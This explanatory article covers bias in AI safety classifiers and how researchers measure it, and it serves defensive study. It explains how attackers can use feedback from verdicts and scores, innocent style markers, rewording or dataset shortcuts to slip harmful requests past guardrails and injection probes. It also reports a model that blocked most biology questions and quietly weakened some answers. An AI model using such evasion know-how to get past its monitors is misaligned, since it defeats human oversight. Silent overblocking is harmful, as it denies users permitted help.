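# How attackers exploit bias in AI safety classifiers, and how testers find and measure it

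## What safety classifiers do, and what bias in them means

A safety classifier is a model that estimates how likely a user's request, or an AI's answer before it is sent, is to be harmful. When the estimate is high enough, the service blocks the exchange. Developers also call these models guardrails or content filters. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that most chat applications use them because language models still produce harmful text despite training meant to prevent it.

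These classifiers learn from examples, and they sometimes learn patterns their makers didn't intend. A classifier may give a harmless question a higher risk score because it contains an alarming word, or give a dangerous request a lower score because it is written in an unfamiliar dialect. Such a classifier is biased, and anyone who knows about the bias can exploit it.

### Kinds of guardrail

An input classifier checks the request before the main model processes it, while an output classifier checks the model's answer. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a benchmark of risky health questions, describes the usual arrangement for input classifiers, in which the service blocks any query the classifier labels unsafe and returns a standard refusal, and passes all other queries to the main model.

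Many guardrails in either position are fine-tuned text classifiers. A developer makes one by further training an existing language model on texts labeled "safe" or "unsafe". *ExpGuard* (2026) lists the best-known ones: Meta's Llama Guard, first built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2; ShieldGemma, a family of models with 2 to 27 billion parameters built on Gemma 2; and WildGuard, built on a Mistral model.

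An LLM judge needs no such training. It is a general language model with a written instruction to decide whether the text that follows is safe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used several Gemini models this way to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Judges can be expensive, since one as capable as the main model can double the cost of every request. They can also run after the main model has responded. Since June 2026, Anthropic has had its newer Claude models assess a large portion of their conversations right after they answer, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. These assessments mark conversations for later review but don't block anything.

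The third kind, the probe, sits inside the main model. While a language model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. The simplest version in Kramár and colleagues' comparison amounts to one line:

score = σ(b + average over all tokens of w · x)

Here x is the list of activations for one token, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the main model already computes the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate model with only 4 billion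 parameters.

Services often chain different kinds of classifiers together. In the system Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic, a probe checks every exchange as the model writes its answer and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a fine-tuned classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. Chaining saves a great deal of money, but it makes the probe's blind spots more important because the more capable classifier never checks what the probe lets through.

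### The threshold and its price

A guardrail classifier produces a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the service blocks content. LLM judges usually return only a verdict, but a score can be recovered from some language-model guardrails. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guardrails for local language use, computes one for Llama Guard from the probability of the first token the model writes. If the token is "unsafe", the score is its probability. If the token is "safe", the score is one minus its probability, so a "safe" with probability 0.8 gives a score of 0.2.

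A classifier's detection rate (also called the true positive rate, or recall) is the share of harmful inputs that it flags. Its false alarm rate (the false positive rate) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Both rates are hard to interpret without knowing how common harmful inputs are.

Suppose a classifier has a detection rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, and 1 percent of the 100,000 requests it screens are harmful. It catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests and misses 100. It also blocks 990 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so more than half of the requests it blocks are harmless. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, the same classifier would catch 90 harmful requests and block 999 harmless ones.

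Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 100 missed attacks, but it would also flag many more harmless requests. The classifier would flag everything it did before, plus texts that scored a little below the old threshold. Many of those texts would be harmless because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1.

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, give measured rates for this trade. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to detect phishing emails, first with a conventional threshold and then with a stricter one, which they set by a statistical procedure that caps the false alarm rate. False alarms fell from 4.0 to 0.8 percent, and detection fell from 93.8 to 87.5 percent. Applied to the 100,000 requests, those rates give the following counts:

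| Setting | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 900 | 100 | 990 |
| Conventional threshold, rates from Bista and colleagues | 938 | 62 | 3,960 |
| Stricter threshold, same source | 875 | 125 | 792 |

Moving from the stricter threshold to the conventional one catches 63 more harmful requests but blocks 3,168 more harmless ones, or about 50 for each extra catch. These figures come from email, and the exact ratio will differ for other traffic, such as chatbot requests. The cap holds only as long as future harmless mail resembles the sample used to set it, and it doesn't guarantee that any harmful mail will be detected.

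Developers balance missed harmful content against false alarms in different ways. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives two thresholds for each of its classifiers. One maximises the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, which treats a percentage point of either as equally important. The other is the lowest score in a collection of known harmful examples. It catches every example in the collection, however many false alarms result, so how well it works depends on how good the collection is. Kramár and colleagues weighted the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate. Cunningham and colleagues started from false alarms, and for most of their comparisons chose thresholds that would refuse 0.1 percent of a public set of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic over a month.

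The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was at the other extreme. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably benign, and says this margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. In biology it covered nearly the whole subject. By August the company had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85 percent fewer cases in which a biology question sent the user to a weaker model. A service can catch more harmful requests by accepting more false alarms, as Anthropic did, but those false alarms affected people with questions about their lab results.

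A single false alarm rate can also mislead, because it depends on whose harmless requests are tested. In Kramár and colleagues' results, a judge built on Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3 percent of ordinary short coding requests and 14.09 percent of harmless cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks. A false alarm rate of zero calls for particular caution. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that a classifier for nuclear weapons queries caught 94.8 percent of them in tests with no false alarms. That is a good result, but even zero false alarms among 300 harmless requests would be compatible with a true rate of 1 percent, the rate at which 990 requests are blocked in the example.

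### What counts as bias

A classifier is biased when its errors can be predicted from a feature of the text that doesn't change how harmful the text is. A classifier that missed 10 percent of harmful requests purely at random would be imperfect but not biased. People use the word "bias" in three senses.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not make a text harmful. Alarming vocabulary is a likely example. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a test on legitimate legal questions that contained high-risk keywords, such as whether a certain kind of post would be a crime under a certain article of the law. A model with no training for this particular task raised false alarms on 85 of the 238 questions, or 35.7 percent. *COGNIT-Guard* describes this pattern as "consistent with" a reliance on keywords. The test does not establish that reliance, because it did not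 repeat the questions with the keywords removed. If the model does rely on keywords, it would also give lower scores to harmful requests in plain vocabulary, which would then be more likely to pass.

A group disparity is a difference in error rates on equivalent content between languages, dialects or groups of people, whatever its cause. It can come from a shortcut, when the feature the classifier relies on is common in one group's speech, or from a shortage of training examples in a language.

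In the last sense, bias means that an LLM judge gives an answer's form more weight than its content. For example, a judge might fail a blunt answer but pass a courteous one that ends with a warning, even though both contain the same hazardous information.

In all three senses of bias, the classifier's verdict depends on a feature that does not affect how harmful the text is. Testers can therefore look for bias with a paired test, in which they write two texts that differ in one feature but have the same meaning, and compare the classifier's verdicts.

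The concern is older than chatbots. In its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces evasion of spam filters to work published in 2004. The concern about fairness came from toxicity scoring for online comments. François and colleagues recall that early versions of Google's Perspective API rated comments as more toxic if they contained words such as "Black", "Muslim" or "gay", and that later research found it over-flagged German.

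### From unfairness to insecurity

A classifier that does badly on a dialect is unfair to the people who ordinarily write in it. They did not choose the dialect to influence the classifier and run into its weakness by chance, whereas an attacker targets that weakness on purpose.

The arithmetic is simple, and rather unpleasant. Go back to the 1,000 harmful requests. Suppose that 100 of them happen to carry some irrelevant feature, and that the classifier catches only 45 of those, while it catches 855 of the other 900. Overall detection is still 90 percent. Nothing in that figure hints at trouble. Now let everyone who sends a harmful request learn about the feature and adopt it. The classifier has not changed, but it catches 450 requests instead of 900 and misses 550 instead of 100. In symbols, if a share p of harmful requests carries the feature, the detection rate is

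p × 45% + (1 − p) × 95%

For ordinary users, habit and chance set p at 0.1, but attackers can raise it to 1 by sending only requests from the group where the classifier has its highest error rate. The error rate in that group, called the worst-group rate, therefore matters because an average over all harmful requests can understate how often these attackers succeed.

Kramár and colleagues' results show that a classifier's detection rate on requests as people first phrase them can be a poor guide to its rate on requests reworded to evade it. The probe they selected caught more than 90 percent of short cyberattack requests, missing 8.58 percent. They then had another model reword such requests and checked that the new versions still drew harmful answers. The probe missed 42.46 percent of these. The Gemini 2.5 Flash judge also missed 8.58 percent of the original requests, and it missed 20.65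 percent of the reworded ones. Rewording changes many features at once, so these numbers do not isolate any single bias, and Kramár and colleagues suspect that some of their data is mislabeled.

Attackers have to find a weak spot before they can use it, and finding one takes work. Cunningham and colleagues paid red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, to try to extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. In about 198,000 attempts against the final system, the red-teamers found one attack that worked on more than five of the questions. How long such a search takes depends heavily on what the attacker can see.

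### What the attacker knows

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, but may be able to send queries and see the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between. They might know the architecture but not the learned weights, for example. For guardrails, a service can most easily control the differences among black-box attackers, such as whether they can send queries and see the outputs.

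Some attackers know nothing about the guardrail and get no feedback from it. They can still guess, or develop an attack on a different model and try it on the guardrail. NIST reports that such attacks often transfer, and one explanation it gives is that separately trained models learn overlapping decision boundaries. Attacks would probably also transfer between two guardrails that learned the same shortcut from similar data. Guessing doesn't require much sophistication. In a case NIST cites, researchers examined 4,600 web page images that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had used simple edits and no optimisation.

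An attacker who can see a classifier's verdicts can use them to test guesses. Most services reveal verdicts because users can see when a request is refused. According to NIST, recent methods that use verdicts or scores typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. However, much of that research concerns images. Text is harder to attack because words can't be changed by tiny amounts and the altered text has to keep its meaning.

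Anthropic has tried two ways of making verdicts less useful to attackers. It says on its support pages that it charges for certain requests blocked before any answer appears, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". It limits the charge to the categories where its false alarm rates are lowest, which seems fair. It also tried hiding the verdict. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5, at its release, would quietly weaken its answers to requests about advanced AI development, and that researchers objected within hours. Hiding the verdict deprives attackers of feedback, but it also leaves innocent users with a bad answer and no way of knowing that a classifier was responsible.

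An attacker can learn more from a classifier's scores than from its verdicts. If a request stays blocked but its score drops from 0.97 to 0.81, the attacker can tell that the last change helped. This is a good reason for a service to keep scores private, but François and colleagues point out that outside evaluators then cannot compute some standard accuracy measures.

Finally, the attacker may have the model itself. This is normal for open-weight guardrails such as Llama Guard, since anyone can download the weights and study them unnoticed, with no limit on queries. NIST's reason for testing under white-box conditions is to learn how a system holds up against the worst case. Its definition of these conditions includes adaptive attackers, who know or learn how the defence behaves and change their input accordingly.

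## How training data teaches a classifier the wrong cues

Many of the biases that attackers exploit come from a classifier's labeled training examples. A label doesn't record why a text is harmful. If the harmful examples also happen to be longer or ruder than the harmless ones, or laid out differently, the classifier can use those differences to predict the labels, and training usually reinforces this.

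### Why training rewards a shortcut

Training minimises a number called the loss. For a single text, the loss is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 2.30 when p is 0.1. Training averages the loss over all the texts and adjusts each of the classifier's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average.

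Suppose a training set has 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts, and an innocent style marker, such as a way of formatting lists, occurs in 10 of the attacks and 200 of the harmless texts. An untrained classifier gives every text a probability of 0.5 of being an attack. Each text with the marker then changes the marker's weight by the text's label (1 for an attack, 0 for a harmless text) minus the predicted probability. The 10 attacks raise the weight by 0.5 each and the 200 harmless texts lower it by 0.5 each, for a net decrease of 95. The classifier starts to treat the marker as a sign of safety, whether or not it has anything to do with harm.

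The pushes shrink as the classifier improves. They cancel out once the average probability it gives to texts with the marker equals the share of attacks among them, which is 10 in 210, or about 5 percent. A classifier that recognised every attack by its intent would reach that average without using the marker, so whether the classifier comes to rely on the marker depends on what else it can learn from the same texts.

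Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, give a condition under which the shortcut should win. They write z for the label and φ(x) for a surface feature of the text x, such as a particular word or its position. The condition is

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If attacks and harmless texts are equally common, the label holds one bit of uncertainty. A feature that settled the label every time would carry the whole bit, and an irrelevant feature would carry none. When a surface feature carries far more information than intent does, a classifier can minimise its loss by relying on the surface feature. It may then reject any text that has the feature, however innocent.

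Taken literally, this condition could almost never hold, because if annotators label texts by intent and make no mistakes, no surface feature can carry more information about the label than intent does. The condition makes more sense if "intent" means the part of the intent that the classifier can extract, which may be small, since recognising a word is much easier than recognising a purpose. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) supports this reading. The study used artificial datasets with two features and varied how well each feature predicted the label and how easily a model could extract it. Both properties affected which feature the models used, and the models could rely too heavily on the easier feature even when the other one predicted the label better.

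A classifier may rely on a shortcut even when a legitimate feature always gives the right label and is as simple a function of the input as the shortcut. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) examines perception tasks that meet both conditions, and standard training still produced models that relied on the shortcut. This happens because the loss never quite reaches zero, so training keeps rewarding extra confidence on examples that the model already gets right, and the shortcut adds confidence on most of them.

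Training examples that break the pattern would discourage the classifier from learning the shortcut. Li and colleagues think classifiers learn surface cues most easily when the training data lacks harmless texts that resemble attacks. When the cue suggests that a text is safe, the missing examples are attacks that contain it.

### How far one feature can move a score

A naive Bayes classifier makes the size of the effect easy to calculate, because its weights come straight from counts. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of an attack divided by the probability of a harmless text. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 0.5, and positive values mean that an attack is more likely. The classifier starts from the log-odds before it has read anything and adds one term for each feature it finds:

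ln(P(feature | attack) / P(feature | harmless))

If attacks and harmless texts are equally common, the starting value is 0. The style marker occurs in 1 percent of attacks and 20 percent of harmless texts, so it contributes ln(0.01/0.20), or about −3.0.

If the other features of a harmful text add up to log-odds of +2.0, the classifier assigns it a 0.88 probability of being an attack, and a service with a threshold of 0.5 blocks it. Adding the marker leaves the text just as harmful but lowers the log-odds to −1.0 and the probability to 0.27, so the text passes.

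In the training data, 20 of every 21 texts with the marker are harmless (assuming equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts), and the classifier has learned this correctly. That proportion holds only until attackers adopt the marker on purpose. If all of them did, and harmless users kept using it at the same rate, the marker's correct contribution would be ln(1/0.20), or about +1.6, but the classifier would keep adding −3.0 until somebody retrained it.

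The overall detection rate would hardly reveal the problem, since only 1 percent of the attacks in the original data contain the marker. The marker's mutual information with the label is also tiny, about 0.08 of a bit, because most texts don't contain it. So a feature can be dangerous without satisfying Li and colleagues' condition, because it can determine the verdict on the texts that contain it even if it provides little information on average.

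Naive Bayes is called naive because it assumes that features occur independently within each class, so two markers that always appear together would count twice, for a total of −6.0. Guardrails that learn all their weights jointly tend to divide the weight between such markers. This is more accurate, but removing one marker may then change very little, because the remaining markers can make up for its absence.

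### Lopsided labels in real training sets

Some real training sets contain cues far more lopsided than 1 percent against 20. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited two datasets that developers use to train classifiers of AI answers. In WildGuardMix, the AI refuses in 10,651 of the 21,286 answers to harmful prompts, and all of these refusals are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, 114 of the 19,750 refusals, or 0.58 percent, are labeled "harmful".

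A cue that never occurs with the harmful label has a ratio of zero in the naive Bayes formula, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Without a correction, the classifier would pass any answer that contained the cue.

A plain refusal is harmless, so the annotators did nothing obviously wrong. The imbalance is consistent with how developers usually build such datasets. They take harmless answers from models trained to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful answers from models without that training. The resulting datasets contain almost no answers that combine refusal language with harmful content, so they do little to teach a classifier to distinguish refusal language from harmless content. Feng and colleagues found that classifiers trained on these datasets missed such answers more often than classifiers trained on a dataset with more varied safe answers. The classifiers also differ in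 other ways, so the result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The data that developers use to train defences against prompt injection has similar problems. A prompt injection is an instruction, hidden in a prompt or document, that is meant to override the system's own instructions. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) identifies three misleading correlations in this data. Certain words are common in the attacks and rare in the harmless examples. Attacks hidden in documents and tool results tend to come late in the prompt, because that is where documents and tool results usually go. Security tasks, such as checking a user's permissions, are overrepresented among the attacks. The next section, on false signs of an attack, covers Li and colleagues' controlled experiments on words and position.

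### The source of a text as a shortcut

Developers often pool many datasets, hoping that variety will reduce the effect of each one's quirks. But pooling creates a new shortcut, because the classifier may learn to recognise which dataset a text came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this could distort standard test results.

Fomin pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, of which 47 percent were malicious. The malicious prompts included plain requests for harmful material, jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse), prompt injections, and attempts to extract hidden information such as passwords. The harmless ones included company emails from Enron and ordinary instructions to chatbots. Fomin merged two password datasets for the main tests, which left 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five contain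 only harmless ones, so the source of any prompt in those eleven datasets determines its label.

The classifiers were probes on the activations of four language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Fomin scored them by AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random scoring gives an AUC of about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

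In a conventional test, five-fold cross-validation, the developer shuffles all the texts together, splits them into five parts, and tests on each part a classifier trained on the other four. Every dataset then appears in both training and testing. A leave-one-dataset-out test trains on all the datasets but one and tests on the one left out:

LODOᵢ = Metric(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

Here Dᵢ is the dataset left out, f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on all the others, and Metric is any measure of performance, such as accuracy or AUC. Each dataset is left out once.

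For probes on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the conventional test gave an AUC of 0.996, which means the probe misranked about 4 in every 1,000 pairs of texts. The leave-one-dataset-out test gave 0.912 when Fomin pooled the predictions for all the datasets, or about 88 misranked pairs in every 1,000. Across the four models, the gap in AUC between the two tests ranged from 0.080 on Gemma-3-27B to 0.165 on Qwen-3.5-2B.

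Six of the datasets come with an official test set, and here the probe's accuracy at a fixed threshold shows what the gap means in practice:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron (company emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks, hijacked instructions) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
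| Qualifire (jailbreaks, role-playing) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Deepset (overridden instructions, political bias) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Safeguard (manipulated context) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron emails are all harmless, so every error on them is a false alarm. The false alarm rate rises from 0.8 to 17.4 percent when the probe is trained without them. On Mosscap, where every error is a miss, the miss rate rises from 0.5 to 20.6 percent. The two accuracy columns use somewhat different samples, but that would hardly explain differences this large.

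A developer can't tell in advance which datasets a probe will fail on. The probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-2B both had AUCs above 0.99 in the conventional test. The Llama probe caught 98.9 percent of the attacks in InjecAgent, a collection of prompt injections hidden in tool results, without having trained on any of them, while the Qwen probe caught none.

Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap. A dataset left out of training may also contain a kind of attack that the other datasets lack, and some of the accuracy would then be lost because the classifier had no examples to learn from. Another of Fomin's results suggests that this matters. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, and the probe averaged 71.1 percent accuracy on them when Fomin left out one dataset at a time. When Fomin left out every dataset of that type, accuracy fell to 44.6 percent. Training on one of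 the two had apparently helped the probe classify the other.

The gap also appears on datasets with more than one label. It was 12.5 points of accuracy on five of these mixed datasets, excluding one that is 95 percent malicious.

### Which features depend on one dataset

Fomin trained another classifier to name a text's source dataset from the activations, to test whether the source was available as a shortcut. It was right 96.6 percent of the time on a transformed version of the activations and 89.1 percent on the untransformed ones, against 5.6 percent for guessing among 18 datasets. The activations therefore contain information about the source, but the evidence that the safety probe uses it is suggestive at best. About 9.2 percent of the length of the probe's weight vector lay along the 16 directions that best distinguished the datasets, compared with 0.4 percent for random directions.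 But harmful requests and company emails differ in subject, so even a good safety probe would share some directions with a source classifier.

Fomin then looked at individual features. A raw activation usually mixes many concepts, so Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites activations as a long list of features of which only a few are active at a time. Ideally each feature corresponds to one concept, such as role-play or the layout of an email. The test of a feature is whether its weight survives when a dataset disappears from training:

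rⱼ = minimum over i of (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

In this formula, wⱼ is the weight of feature j in the classifier trained on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset i. A retention of 1 means the weight didn't depend on any single dataset. A retention near 0 means the feature mattered only because of one dataset, and a negative retention means its weight changed sign. One feature that was much more active on malicious than on harmless texts kept 3 percent of its weight without the Jayavibhav dataset.

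Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention fell below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28 percent) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44 percent) on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cutoff, rising on Llama from 14 percent at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56 percent at 0.7.

Eight of the 14 were active about as often on harmless texts as on malicious ones, so a developer who compared the two rates might have caught them. The other six were active at least one and a half times as often on malicious texts as on harmless ones, so they would have looked like good evidence of an attack.

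Legitimate features can also have low retention. Mosscap contributed six of these shortcuts, more than any other dataset, but it also supplied nearly all the examples of password extraction. A feature that responded to attempts to extract a password would lose most of its weight without Mosscap, even though those attempts are what make the prompts attacks. Low retention shows that a feature depends on one dataset, which is a reason to inspect it.

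Fomin does not claim that the 14 shortcuts cause the gap, and this is the finding's most important limit. If they did, removing them should have changed performance on datasets left out of training, but average AUC on the mixed datasets only went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other features that carry overlapping information, which the classifier can use instead, much as it could with correlated style markers. None of the seven standard fixes Fomin tried closed the gap either (see the section on repairs).

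*When Benchmarks Lie* shows that conventional tests greatly overstate how well these probes handle unfamiliar data. It does not show how much of the shortfall comes from shortcuts. Measuring that requires an experiment that changes the suspected cue and keeps everything else the same.

### Probes that learn the shape of a conversation

Research on AI agents has come closer to such an experiment. An agent reads emails, web pages and files as it works, and any of them may contain a prompt injection. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when an agent had just read one. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an assistant working in banking, an office workspace, Slack and travel booking. Across eight models, their best probes had AUCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on applications, attacks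 and system instructions, none of which were in the training data.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) examined what a score like that can show. Kale and Vishwanath reproduced the training method on six open models, with about 23,000 agent runs per model. In the standard data, every run is under attack. The positive examples are moments when the agent has just read injected text, and the negative examples are other moments in the same runs. So the two groups differ in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read, as well as in whether there is an injection.

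Kale and Vishwanath built a baseline that ignores the content of the conversation. It uses only seven numbers, four describing the position in the conversation and three describing the lengths of the prompt and tool results. It reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications that were in the training data and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones, while the probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. Because the baseline scores nearly as well as the probes, a high score on this test is weak evidence that a probe detects injections.

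An earlier study of one model that operates websites, *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026), found that a baseline using four numbers reached an AUC of 1.000 on two kinds of injected text. But one of those numbers was the difference in length between the attacked prompt and its clean version, which no deployed system would have. The probes reached only 0.705 and 0.771, so they evidently did not make full use of the shortcut. A successful baseline shows that a classifier could have used a shortcut, but it takes further tests to find out whether it did.

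In a further set of paired tests, Kale and Vishwanath matched each attack with three harmless counterparts, none of which should trigger the probe. The first, which they call the clean twin, is the same moment of the same task from a run without an injection. The second is a look-alike that puts an innocent notice in the attack's formatting. The third contains an ordinary instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

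The table gives median results over the six models, at a threshold of 0.5, for applications that were in the training data. The second classifier is a logistic regression, which also has one weight per activation but is trained differently. Matched data is the standard data plus clean runs, look-alikes and attacks without their usual formatting.

| Classifier and training data | AUC, attacks against clean twins | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged |
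|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe, standard data | 0.87 | 80% | 98% | 90% |
| Second classifier, standard data | 0.92 | 59% | 95% | 81% |
| Second classifier, matched data | 0.98 | 17% | 11% | 33% |

The standard probe flagged four in five moments that contained no injection. It had still learned something about injections, since it ranked an attack above its clean counterpart 87 percent of the time. When Kale and Vishwanath tested the seven-number baseline on the same comparison, its AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75.

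Dong and colleagues used the difference in AUC between the training data and unfamiliar settings as a sign of how much a probe relied on shortcuts, and found that the difference narrowed as the training set grew. This is good evidence against shortcuts peculiar to the training settings, but it cannot rule out a shortcut that works equally well in familiar and unfamiliar settings. The position of an injection in AgentDojo is such a shortcut, and training on more data of the same kind would only make the probe rely on it more.

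Kale and Vishwanath, like Fomin, found that a near-perfect score in a standard test can come partly from the way researchers assembled the data. Their evidence about the cause is better. The last two rows of the table use the same type of classifier, so the training data accounts for the drop in false alarms. Each addition to the training data mostly removed the shortcut it targeted. In a separate comparison, adding clean twins alone cut false alarms on twins from 57 to 22 percent, while adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation cut them only to 45 percent. Adding look-alikes alone cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96 to 12 percent.

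These false alarms cost money even when the probe blocks nothing. Like the probe in Cunningham and colleagues' system, an injection probe usually passes suspicious material to a slower classifier. If 1 percent of tool results contained an attack, the standard probe with a threshold of 0.5 would send 315,000 of every million results for a second check, compared with 74,000 for the classifier trained on matched data.

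A stricter threshold hides much of the problem. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag only 1 percent of normal tool results in the training applications, the standard probe flagged 22 percent of look-alikes instead of 98 percent. It also caught 79 percent of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 95 percent for the classifier trained on matched data. Most of that improvement came from changing the classifier rather than the data, since the second classifier caught 91 percent even when trained on the standard data.

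In applications absent from training, the classifier trained on matched data still raised few false alarms at a threshold of 0.5, flagging 6 percent of clean twins and 10 percent of look-alikes. But it caught only 58 percent of attacks written as plain text, while the standard probe caught 95 percent. With a threshold set on the new application's own traffic, the standard probe also caught more of the attacks that fooled the agent, 87 percent against 74 percent. The classifier may also have learned cues from the matched data that are specific to AgentDojo, such as the attacker's bank account or email address, which the benchmark reuses throughout an application.

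## Words, position and topic as false signs of an attack

Researchers have tested whether three cues mislead defences against prompt injection: words that are common in attacks, a late position in the prompt, and certain subjects. Most of these experiments use harmless text, so they measure false alarms. There is less evidence on whether the same cues also cause missed attacks.

Some of the defences are guardrail classifiers. Others, notably StruQ and SecAlign, fine-tune the main model to ignore instructions in the data it is processing. These have no separate classifier, so a refusal or a missing answer takes the place of a flag.

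### Words that are common in attacks

Attack collections overrepresent some words partly because of how researchers gather the attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched its material for 3,963 known indicators, such as phrases that tell a model to disregard its instructions, then checked every match by hand. The manual check removes harmless matches, but it can't recover injections that contain no indicators. In a training set built this way, every attack would contain at least one indicator.

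To measure what such words do to harmless text, Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a benchmark called NotInject. They ranked words by frequency in a set of injections and in a set of ordinary requests, and gave each word w the score

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

where R_b is the word's rank in the ordinary requests and R_m its rank in the injections. A word that ranks 2,000th in ordinary requests and 50th in injections scores 1,950. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise then removed high-scoring words that had no real link to attacks. Finally, GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences around the remaining trigger words, 113 each with one, two and three of them, and Li and Liu reviewed the sentences by hand.

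The table compares false alarms on NotInject with those on ordinary harmless requests from two other benchmarks, PINT and WildGuard. The last two columns give detection rates on PINT's injections and on BIPIA, a benchmark of injections hidden in outside content. The first five systems are dedicated injection detectors, Llama Guard 3 is a general guardrail, and GPT-4o served as an LLM judge.

| System | Ordinary requests flagged | NotInject sentences flagged | PINT attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
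|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fmops | 65.4% | 94.4% | 98.3% | 88.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 94.7% | 98.3% | 84.7% |
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 73.2% | 99.1% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 88.5% | 8.7% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 96.4% | 12.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 16.9% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 13.3% | 92.2% | 66.0% |

ProtectAIv2's accuracy on harmless text fell from 86.2 percent on ordinary requests to 56.6 percent on NotInject. Li and Liu call the lower score close to random guessing, which is a little misleading because every NotInject sentence is harmless, so a detector that flagged nothing would score 100 percent. Llama Guard 3 came close to that score but missed most of the attacks. Fmops, Deepset and PromptGuard have a more basic problem because they flagged about two thirds or more of ordinary requests too.

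More trigger words generally meant more false alarms. ProtectAIv2 flagged 23.9 percent of the sentences with one trigger word, 52.2 percent of those with two and 54.0 percent of those with three. Some of this increase may come from subject matter, because 41 of the sentences with three trigger words are about technical subjects such as programming, compared with 16 of those with one.

Li and Liu also saw the bias grow while training their own detector. They added 435 injections in formats that their data underrepresented, such as tables and log files. Detection rose from 70.2 to 76.0 percent, but false alarms on NotInject rose from 24.8 to 35.7 percent. They then reduced the false alarms by retraining on harmless sentences full of suspect words (see the section on repairs).

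General guardrails tend to do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found no false alarms from ShieldGemma or LLaDA-Guard, the new guardrail it proposes. On the sentences with three trigger words, WildGuard flagged 2.7 percent, Qwen3Guard 3.5 percent and Granite 10.6 percent. These results are hard to interpret without each guardrail's detection rate for injections, because a guardrail that looks for harmful content may not react to injections, as Llama Guard 3's results suggest.

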